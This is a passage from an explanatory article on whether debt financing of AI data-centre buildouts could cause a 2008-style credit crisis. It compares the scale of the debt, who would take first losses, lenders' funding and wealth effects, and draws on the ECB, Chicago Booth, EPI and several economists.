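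Earlier booms ended with a slowdown of about the same size. Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth in the following year was more than one percentage point below its average during the boom. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP. Many other things happen when a boom ends, so the fall in investment may not have caused the whole slowdown.

Governments and central banks might find it harder to respond than they did in 2008. Many governments already have large debts, and major central banks have been raising interest rates to control inflation. Central banks could cut rates if AI investment collapsed, but might hesitate if energy prices were still pushing up inflation.

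### How much is this like 2008?

According to Colliander, the ECB compares the rapid move to debt with both the dot-com bubble and the American mortgage bubble of the early 2000s, though it doesn't call AI a bubble. Some of the similarities with the mortgage bubble are real. Borrowers have put a lot of debt in separate companies, where outsiders can't easily see it. Investors rely on guarantees from companies that would be weakest when the guarantees were needed. Many loans that look independent depend on the same assumption, which was rising house prices then and is demand for computing now.

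The differences are larger at present:

| | 2008 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt at the centre | More than $10 trillion of US home mortgages | About $1.07 trillion |
| First losses | Often at banks and other heavily indebted firms | Mostly at private funds and their investors |
| Lenders' own funding | Much of it short-term | Mostly long-term |
| Lost spending per dollar of lost wealth | Four to six cents for housing | About two cents for shares |

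The investment bank Lehman Brothers had assets worth about 31 times its equity at the end of 2007, so a fall of just over 3% in their value could wipe out that equity. It also had to renew much of its borrowing every day. The private-credit fund in the earlier example could lose 60% of its assets before its bank lost anything, and its investors couldn't withdraw overnight.

Chicago Booth and EPI both conclude that AI debt isn't a repeat of 2008, but EPI's argument is partly out of date. In early 2026, EPI was reassured that companies were paying for most of the buildout with their profits. The ECB has since found that most hyperscalers spent more cash on investment this year than their operations brought in. Chicago Booth's argument holds up better because it depends on which lenders would take the losses.

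Gomes also rejects the comparison with subprime mortgages, but thinks regulators could again overlook a new kind of lending until it threatens the whole system. Schmedders goes further and argues that the financing could turn a technology bust into a credit crisis. That would probably require several large customers to cut their spending at a time when many loans are falling due, such as 2027 to 2029.

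The situation would also become more like 2008 if AI debt kept growing. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that private credit to AI firms could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. At $600 billion, it would make up about a fifth of all private credit if other lending stayed the same, up from almost 8% now.
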